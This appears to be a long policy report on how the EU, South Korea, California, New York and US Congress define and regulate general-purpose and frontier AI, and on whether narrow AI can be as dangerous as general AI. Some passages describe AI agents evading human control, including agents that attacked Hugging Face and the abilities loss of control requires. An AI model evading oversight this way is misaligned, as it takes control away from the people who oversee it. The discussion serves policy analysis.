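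This category includes both narrow and general systems. It covers a program that only draws portraits and a chatbot that can do thousands of tasks, but not AlphaGo or a program that reads X-rays. That makes sense for a government whose main concern is content, because a narrow image generator can forge a photograph of an official as well as a general model can. The category is much less useful for identifying other dangers, because it doesn't distinguish a model that can break into computer networks from one that writes birthday cards.

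Other governments have made similar choices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals from places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, India and Brazil. Only 42 of these documents define general-purpose AI or an equivalent class. They contain 52 definitions in all, and the most common term is "generative AI". Eighteen definitions identify the technology only by what it produces. Just over two thirds of the 52 do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, the property that makes a model general-purpose.

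The term "generative AI" is probably popular because it is easy to apply. An official can see that a program has produced a video, but has to choose a list of tasks and a standard of performance before deciding whether the program is general-purpose. The term also suits the bodies that write the rules. Schwab and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 public bodies in their sample existed before they took on AI work. Many already regulated a particular kind of content or business. An electoral court that wants to stop forged campaign videos needs to know whether a video is synthetic, but doesn't need to know what else the software can do.

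For the same reason, a binding law can often do without a definition. A law against fake sexual images, for example, can describe the images. Only five of the 20 binding instruments in the study define general-purpose AI or something like it, compared with nearly half of the guidelines, strategies and other non-binding documents. A definition matters more when a law requires developers to test their models, because developers then have to know whether their models are covered. Only the EU and South Korea settle this with a numerical threshold or a power to designate particular models. Elsewhere, developers have to compare their models with a written description.

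### A number in place of a list of dangers

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its abilities. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

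A developer cannot know before training whether its model will meet such a definition, and may still be unsure afterwards. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations at the time. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft of the finished model, and their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other lawmakers kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

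South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems above a compute threshold, and to set up a process for dealing with safety incidents. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but covers only systems that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company whose system exceeds the threshold could therefore still argue that these requirements don't apply to it.

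The Korean act also has two categories that do not depend on compute. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. They have further duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems for uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. A product can belong to several categories at once, so a hiring tool built on a very large model could have to meet the rules for its output, its use and its training compute.

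### Adding the developer's revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies one test to the model and another to the company. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. As under the EU's rules, a chess program would not qualify, however much compute its training used.

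Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state (normally within 15 days), and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a *large* frontier developer and must also publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented it as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

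New York and Illinois followed with similar laws that take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports signs of a wider consensus that developers of frontier models should publish safety frameworks.

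The revenue test spares small companies the more expensive duties, but revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. The AI company Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. A laboratory like that could spend all its money on a single frontier model and still not count as large under California's law. It might pass the $500 million threshold in its first year of substantial sales, but only after it had trained and released the model.

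### The bills in Congress

Proposals in Congress have been moving from revenue towards spending as the test for which AI companies to regulate. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have used California's figure of $500 million in yearly revenue, according to ArcaMax. It would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would select companies by their investment in AI as well as their revenue.

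The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines foundation models and frontier models almost as California's law does. It sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also have to let a licensed independent organisation assess whether their precautions were adequate. Each tier keeps the duties of the one below it, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026).

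Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said that tying coverage to investment would let "smaller innovators" spend their time on technology rather than red tape, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte. The spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test does not. A laboratory with $20 million a year in sales and $400 million a year in development costs would be a large developer under the July text but not in California. The bill would still exclude a laboratory with no sales, because it requires both revenue and spending.

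By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had appeared: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three mainly by the powers they would give the government. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

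These powers make it more important to define the covered models well. A developer whose harmless model meets California's threshold has to publish some extra documents, but under a licensing law the same developer may have to wait months to sell the model. Leaving out a dangerous model also matters more under a licensing law, since people may assume that any model on sale has passed the government's tests. The press release for MONITOR, as carried by Targeted News Service, describes oversight for "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. Because a model can be advanced without being dangerous, or dangerous without being advanced, a legal definition has to specify how such models are treated.

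SAFE would partly avoid relying on a single measure. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government's AI testing centre limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs used to develop frontier models. Officials could therefore set limits on test results, compute, or both. Compute limits would be easier to enforce, but a developer that found a more efficient way to train could stay within them while its models improved faster than expected.

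### Three models under three laws

Suppose three companies each offer a chatbot to the public in the EU, South Korea and California. The first has $2 billion in yearly revenue and trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second has $100 million in revenue and used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The third is a small company that used 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a small model partly on answers generated by a much larger model, a method called distillation.

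| Model | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, company with $2 billion in revenue | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Below the threshold for safety duties | Not a frontier model, so no duties under SB 53 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, company with $100 million in revenue | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Safety duties, if it also meets the tests for advanced technology and serious impact | Frontier model from a smaller developer: basic disclosure and incident reports |
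| 5 × 10²³ FLOP, distilled from a larger model | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates it | Below the threshold for safety duties | Not a frontier model, so no duties under SB 53 |

The EU treats the first two models alike because its presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the other two places. In California the company with twenty times the revenue has no duties, because revenue matters only once a company has trained a frontier model. If it slightly more than doubled its training compute, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP and take on the full set of duties. The July FRONTIER Act would also exempt this company. The second company would have enough revenue to count as large under that bill, so its position would depend on whether it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years.

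Schwab and colleagues classify France and Canada as having no frontier developer because models from the leading developers there, Mistral AI and Cohere, have an estimated training compute below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A European official could still require more of a Mistral model than a Californian official could, because the EU's threshold is 10²⁵.

The distilled model faces the lightest rules everywhere, although it may do some tasks nearly as well as the model it learned from. This would change little if a very large laboratory had made it. The July FRONTIER Act would require the laboratory to have a safety framework, but the framework would only have to cover its frontier models.

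### Why legislators chose compute

A developer has to plan its training compute in advance, because it must reserve the chips and pay for them. Training a model with 10¹² parameters on about 17 trillion word-pieces of text takes roughly 10²⁶ FLOP by the usual estimate. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company knows when it is about to spend that much, and an auditor can check its invoices and computer logs.

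The price of crossing the threshold also limits the number of companies affected. Most university research falls below it, so the law needs no special exemption for that work. Officials with a small staff can concentrate on a few developers that can afford lawyers and safety teams.

Compute is also related to ability. Developers have found that language models predict text better when trained with more compute, provided that the size of the model and the amount of text also increase sensibly. Better prediction has generally brought better performance on other tasks. This relationship does not predict which abilities a model will gain, but it makes 10²⁶ FLOP a more useful warning than, for example, a company's number of employees.

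Testing a model's abilities would be closer to what the laws are meant to control, but a model can't be tested until it exists, and its developer can influence the result. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers on AI governance, argued in 2024 that compute works best as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which precautions it needed. On this view, a threshold that catches some harmless models is a smaller problem than one that misses dangerous ones.

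### Better algorithms, distillation and longer thinking

The compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language models, it had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that required 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would have required about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is less than half the EU's threshold and about 4% of California's.

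One example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It was trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces and uses 37 billion of its parameters for each one, so by the usual estimate its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It outperformed the original GPT-4 of 2023 on many tests, although Epoch AI put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore below the EU's threshold, even though the weaker GPT-4 was above it.

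A fixed threshold can also become too low as developers spend more on training each year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, some of which were no longer close to the best. The threshold can therefore include too many mediocre models while missing efficient ones that are more capable.

Legislators have prepared mainly for the threshold becoming too low. The July FRONTIER Act requires an official in the Commerce Department to review the threshold at least every two years and take account of better algorithms, but the official may only raise it. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP became as dangerous as a model trained with 10²⁶ had been, only Congress could bring it under the law. SB 53 is more flexible in principle, because it has California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, though the legislature would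 have to adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Distillation can make a model more capable than its recorded compute suggests. Suppose a large model solves a million programming problems and writes out its reasoning, and a developer trains a small model on these solutions. The small model learns methods from the solutions and can keep much of the large model's skill at similar tasks, though it usually loses some of its range. The small model's recorded total does not include the compute used to train the large model. The EU does count compute used to generate synthetic training data, but producing the solutions takes far less compute than training the large model.

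New York's legislature tried to address this problem in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Coverage therefore depended partly on where a model's abilities came from, but models distilled for less would not have been covered. The rule would also have been hard to enforce against a foreign company that had secretly collected millions of answers from an American chatbot. A bill described by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) treats such "distillation attacks" as a security threat and would let AI companies share information about them.

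Compute thresholds also leave out the operations a model performs when people use it. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each word-piece it writes, so a model with 10¹¹ parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of a thousand word-pieces. If it writes ten million word-pieces, testing and discarding ideas, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and may solve a problem it failed to solve the first time. Its training compute is the same in both cases. The large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from software that preserved its reasoning, with no further training.

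The American definitions address part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason for longer, as training compute. They leave out the compute a model uses when it reasons. A law could limit or record the compute available to each user, but that would require monitoring how people use a model, whereas a training threshold only requires information from the model's developer.

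### Regulating the company instead of the model

If a single model's training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to its abilities, legislators could base rules on the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested applying the rules to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. The duties would then cover a company's activities generally, whichever model they involved.

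A company-based rule fits some risks better than a model threshold does. A laboratory may be dangerous because thieves can steal its research, because it gives experimental agents too much access, or because its managers ignore warnings. None of these problems depends on a model reaching 10²⁶ FLOP. A company-based rule could also cover the laboratory's distilled models and internal experiments. Companies already keep accounts of their spending. A more efficient training method would not immediately exempt a large laboratory.

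Spending is still an indirect measure of danger, and a small group can do a lot with published methods and a distilled model. A company might also divide its work among subsidiaries, which is why the American laws count affiliates together. Accountants would have to decide which costs belong to AI. The July FRONTIER Act counts money spent on development, training, modification, security and evaluation, so a company that hired more safety testers would come closer to the threshold. That is an odd incentive, though at $1 billion it would rarely change anyone's behaviour.

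The bill was not really company-based either, because a company's finances mattered only after it had trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on many efficient models, each trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP, would have no duties under the bill, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover it. However, a company-based law might also cover a firm that spends $1 billion on software for self-driving cars, unless legislators add a condition about the kind of AI the firm develops. That condition would again require a definition of general-purpose or frontier AI.

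### Regulating uses instead of models

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should focus mainly on uses. It points out that narrow systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raise similar concerns about discrimination and the right to an explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and each use brings different dangers. A story might be unsuitable for children, a legal document might cite an invented case, and code might have a security flaw.

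A rule for the model itself cannot take these details into account. According to Wang and colleagues, regulators must then rely on technical properties such as compute and size, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". General-purpose models are also harder to test. An examiner can check a hiring program against a known set of inputs and outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its score on a standard test may be a poor predictor of how it will perform in a particular office.

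Wang and colleagues also give an example of legislators mixing up the two kinds of AI. New Mexico's HB 60 defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but required developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the income and debts that its credit-scoring program considers, but a developer has no comparable list for a sentence written by a language model.

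California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a similar argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. He objected that the bill did not consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings, and warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The expert group he had convened between the two decisions favoured compute over other measures of cost, but thought it best to combine it with other criteria. SB 53 also required less of developers, who had to publish their safety plans but did not have to meet SB 1047's stricter duties to prevent critical harm.

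The argument for regulating uses is convincing for hiring and lending, where the harm depends on what an employer or a bank does with the answer. It is weaker for the dangers that the frontier laws were written to address, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack has that ability whether its owner sells it as a tutor or a tax adviser. The July FRONTIER Act has a fairly specific objective, although Wang and colleagues say that rules for general-purpose models lack a shared one. The act concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or escape from human control.

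Dangerous events also don't always involve a customer's use, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Schwab and colleagues add that rules about use can generally be enforced only after somebody does something wrong, while a regulator can test for an ability before release. Yet of the 127 existing prohibitions in their study, 90 ban a use, 24 an ability and 13 a harmful result. None specifies how much of a dangerous ability a model must have before the ban applies.

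A legislature can combine approaches. Wang and colleagues want regulators to use technical measures sparingly, which leaves room for a compute threshold used only to decide whom to examine. Rules about use could then cover the hiring tool, and tests for particular abilities could determine which models need stronger precautions. The hardest part is deciding which test results should trigger those precautions. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act both leave that decision largely to the developer, which chooses the level of risk at which its own safety framework requires it to act.

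## Can narrow AI be as dangerous as general AI?

Narrow AI systems have already helped to impoverish families and killed a pedestrian, and specialised models in biology might contribute to a much larger disaster. Yet many people who write laws about AI, or argue about its risks, assume that it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more general. The experts who reassured the public in 2016 expected catastrophe only from general AI, and California's frontier law exempts a model that does one job.

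### A fraud score for Dutch parents

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families with low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so a family can end up owing money without having done anything wrong. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a program called the risk classification model, whose only task was to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate.

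According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the program gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. When a score was high, the authority stopped the family's payments and had a civil servant investigate. The civil servant could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Officials then applied harsh rules. They could reclaim everything a family had received over a missing signature, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, they assumed without checking that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused repayment in instalments. Low-income families often owed the most because they had received the most. Some lost their homes, and some parents divorced. The authority also had to recover enough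 money to pay for its fraud detection, so it had a reason to reclaim benefits whether or not the accusations were true. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Nobody knows how many families suffered. The government has compensated 44,000 people with €30,000 or more each, at least €1.3 billion in total. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources believe that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, which would leave at most 24,000 who were. The government had counted parents as victims if the tax authority seemed to have stopped their benefits without a warning letter, but the sources say many had received one. The finance ministry answered that it could not draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file.

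The government is still dealing with the damage. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September the foundation handling most claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month, but needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the cabinet's target for the end of 2027. Three members of parliament have since asked about a November ruling in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

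These figures cover the whole scandal, and the program was only one of its causes, a "small but important" part according to Amnesty International. The same rules would have ruined a family that officials had picked at random. The program made officials more likely to pick families without Dutch citizenship. The country's data protection authority found the tax office's approach "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation", as DutchNews.nl (2024) reports. Officials would still have stopped the payments if a general model had done the same job.

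Even a simple program can do this kind of harm. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, gives the example of British school grades in 2020. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, regulators used decades-old statistical methods to calculate grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Students and parents complained about bias and secrecy, and senior civil servants resigned. O'Shaughnessy wants regulators to define AI broadly by default, because people tend to trust simple formulas and overlook the harm they do. But a broad definition can be hard to agree on. In New York City, a task force on automated decisions spent much of its eighteen months arguing over what to cover, after one agency objected that the definition might include formulas in spreadsheets.

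### A self-driving car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

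The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

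The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to react during that second, but she had been looking down towards her phone, and the car didn't warn her until the second was over.

The car had enough room to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and braking from 45 mph within the limits Uber had set for the software takes about 42 metres.

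The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Investigators also criticised Arizona for doing too little to oversee tests of self-driving cars. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous eighteen months, most of them minor.

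The narrowness of Uber's software was part of the danger here. An attentive human driver knows that someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, wherever she crosses, and that she will probably keep walking. The software had to assign her to one of a few categories and predict her movements from that category. In an unpredictable place like a public road, a system with a broader understanding of the world may be safer than a narrow one.

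### Specialised models in biology

The Dutch families and the woman in Tempe were harmed because institutions relied on flawed programs. In biology, the worry is that a specialised model might work very well and that someone might use it to cause a catastrophe.

Biological models learn patterns from DNA or proteins much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold does, and to design new proteins for medicines. Some of the knowledge that helps in designing medicines also helps in designing poisons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that software they used to avoid toxic molecules could also propose thousands of them, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of these molecules. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) warns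 of the same kind of misuse.

In a March 2025 assessment of biological models, the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus, partly because there was too little suitable data to train a model to do so. Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reported that a model had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked. The researchers had started from a known virus and had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the model's training data. This was still a long way from designing a human disease, but it showed that a reassuring assessment can go out of date within months.

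Turning a design into a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill that a biological model does not supply.

### How governments have dealt with narrow AI since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its main threshold (Federal Register, 2023).

The lower threshold made sense because biological models are much smaller than the leading language models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is twenty times the lower threshold but a fiftieth of the main one. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the study of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations by Epoch AI's estimate and would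 have fallen below even the lower threshold.

Biological models did not fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model well, because the definition required training on broad data and DNA alone is hardly broad. The order's interim rules still required developers to report models trained only on DNA. The drafters had put a rule about one dangerous subject inside a system designed for general models.

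President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 appeared, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). The EU's and California's rules for powerful models do not fill the gap, because both exclude narrow models. In California, a company could train a biological model a hundred times as large as Evo 2 without counting as a frontier developer.

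Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. The British government had defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, as the legal news service Out-Law News noted. But *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed to there and the UK government published, also covers "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It lists biotechnology and cybersecurity among the main areas of concern.

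The declaration leaves out most narrow systems because it covers only those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Dutch fraud score would not qualify, although the declaration separately mentions fairness and bias among AI's everyday problems. It does not explain how to compare the capabilities of a DNA model with those of a chatbot, and nobody has had to decide because the declaration imposes no legal duties.

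In February 2024 the UK government divided the AI that worried it most into three categories:

- Highly capable general-purpose AI can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced existing models.
- Highly capable narrow AI reaches that level on a narrow set of tasks, normally in one field such as biology, and is usually superhuman at them.
- Agentic AI can complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet, programming software and narrow AI models.

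The first two categories differ in the range of tasks a system can do, while the third depends on whether a system can keep working towards a goal. A general model that works as an agent therefore belongs in two of them.

The UK government considered new duties mainly for developers of general-purpose systems, whose legal responsibilities were the least clear and whose products did not fit any one regulator's remit. Ropes & Gray's *UK Government Develops Its AI Regulation Framework* notes that the other two categories would receive less attention. The government thought existing regulators were more likely to be able to handle narrow systems, but that narrow systems with dangerous capabilities might need other measures.

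Relying on sector regulators is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can keep it out of hospitals. It works badly for a biological model that anyone can download. A medicines regulator examines a new molecule when a company asks permission to test or sell it, and someone who wants to make a poison won't ask for permission.

British and American policy has changed since then. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to legislate for developers of "the most powerful" models. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and made chemical and biological weapons one of its priorities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing frontier models for such dangers. It also proposed that federally funded research institutions should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders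 and customers. Biden's order had promoted similar screening. Screening has the advantage of applying whether a design came from a narrow model, a general model or a person, but it works only if suppliers take part.

A US presidential order puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Hujber traces part of the thinking behind it to a biotechnology commission that wanted the Energy Department to create a "Web of Biological Data". The National Academies found that a shortage of data was holding back the most dangerous biological tools, so large new collections could help people who want to misuse those tools as well as medical researchers. Officials could reduce this risk by restricting access to the most sensitive data on pathogens.

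### What generality adds

Narrow AI can be dangerous, but a wide range of abilities creates some risks of its own. One is that a flaw in a general model can cause harm in unrelated fields, as in the UK government's example of the same bias harming both patients and job applicants. How far the harm spreads depends partly on how many people use the system, since a narrow credit-scoring program would also spread its bias widely if every bank used it. But an official who finds a flaw in the credit program knows to look at loans, while one who finds a flaw in a general model first has to find out what people are using it for.

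Another risk is that a general model can help with every part of a dangerous project. Suppose a project has five necessary steps, and an amateur has a 30% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A narrow tool that makes one step certain raises the chance to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A general assistant that raises the chance at every step to 60% brings the total to 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, almost ten times the chance with the narrow tool.

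An expert may gain more from the narrow tool. If she has a 95% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth, she will finish about 0.8% of the time. A tool that makes the fifth step certain raises this to about 81%, while a general assistant with no knowledge beyond hers adds very little. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink made a similar distinction in 2023, arguing that language models could make biological weapons accessible to more people, while biological design tools could increase the harm experts can cause.

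General models have since become more likely to know more than experts. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of the questions on a test of practical virology problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. This result weakens the assumption that only a specialised model can have specialised knowledge, though it does not show that an amateur could use the answers in a laboratory.

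Loss of control is the risk that depends most on breadth. Narrow programs sometimes run out of control. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. But the software did nothing to stop staff from shutting it down, because it had no information about them and could not plan around them. A system that deliberately evaded control would have to anticipate what people might do, understand the computers it ran on, and try something else when its first plan failed. A DNA model has none of these abilities, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed several of them.

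Breadth makes this kind of behaviour possible but not inevitable. The UK government notes that experts disagree about how likely future agents are to reduce human control. A general model that can only answer questions has few ways to act, and its training affects whether it would behave this way.

### General models that use specialised tools

A general model does not need every skill itself if it can operate other software. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to the internet, programming software and laboratory equipment. Their system, Coscientist, could plan and carry out well-known chemical reactions from a request in plain English. An agent could similarly operate a biological model, preparing its inputs and explaining its results to someone who did not know how to use it.

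Testing the two models separately could therefore give false reassurance. In the five-step example, the amateur had a 7.8% chance of success with the general assistant alone and 0.8% with the narrow tool alone. If the assistant helps with four steps and operates the tool for the fifth, the chance rises to 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Evaluators could correctly find that the general model is weak at the hardest step and that the biological model is useless to amateurs, but miss what the two can do together.

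Systems are also harder to classify by range because an agent can do new tasks whenever someone connects a new tool to it. EU law lets the European Commission consider a model's tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. The developer of a powerful biological model could offer it only through a website that checks each customer's identity, which would help whether a person or an agent was using the model. The check would not help if people could download the model and run it themselves.

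### Which risks depend on range, ability or use

These risks can be sorted by changing one property of a system and asking whether the danger remains. If Dutch officials had used their fraud score only to decide which families to offer help with the form, the program would not have ruined anyone, though it would still have treated foreigners differently. Uber's software would have been just as bad at recognising pedestrians on a closed track, but it would not have killed one. In both cases the harm depended mainly on where people used the system and what they allowed it to decide. Rules for particular uses, like the EU's for high-risk systems, suit these dangers best.

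Changing where a powerful biological model is used does little to make it safe, because anyone with a copy can use the same abilities. The danger depends on how well the model does its one task and who can get a copy. A law limited to general-purpose models does not cover it, and a law based on intended purpose may not either, because its developer intends it for medicine.

An AI system's range matters most when an amateur needs help with a long project, when people find uses that nobody foresaw, or when the system might evade control. Even in these cases, range is dangerous only when combined with enough skill, and evading control also requires autonomy. In 2020, GPT-3 had a very wide range but was too unreliable to help much with anything difficult. Uber's self-driving car had already killed someone by then, but a regulator who ranked the danger of AI systems by range alone would have put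 GPT-3 far above the car's software.

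## Should the law permit narrow AI and restrict general AI?

In 2016 experts cited the narrowness of existing AI as a reason not to worry. Some researchers and campaigners now want the law to keep the most powerful AI limited. Under their proposals, companies could keep building specialised tools, but nobody could build a system that outperforms people at almost everything and acts on its own, at least until scientists know how to control it. The proposals grew out of an older idea that a very capable machine would be safe if it only gave advice.

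### Tools that advise and agents that act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could. The driver can still ignore the route or change the settings, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into following its directions.

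Karnofsky compared two programs, a tool and an agent. Both first calculate the action that would best achieve some measurable result. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, including the likely side effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, even in a general system. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his expectation that a "tool-AGI" would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. His distinction was therefore about autonomy, and a tool in his sense could have any range of abilities. Later writers often use "tool AI" for systems with a limited range as well.

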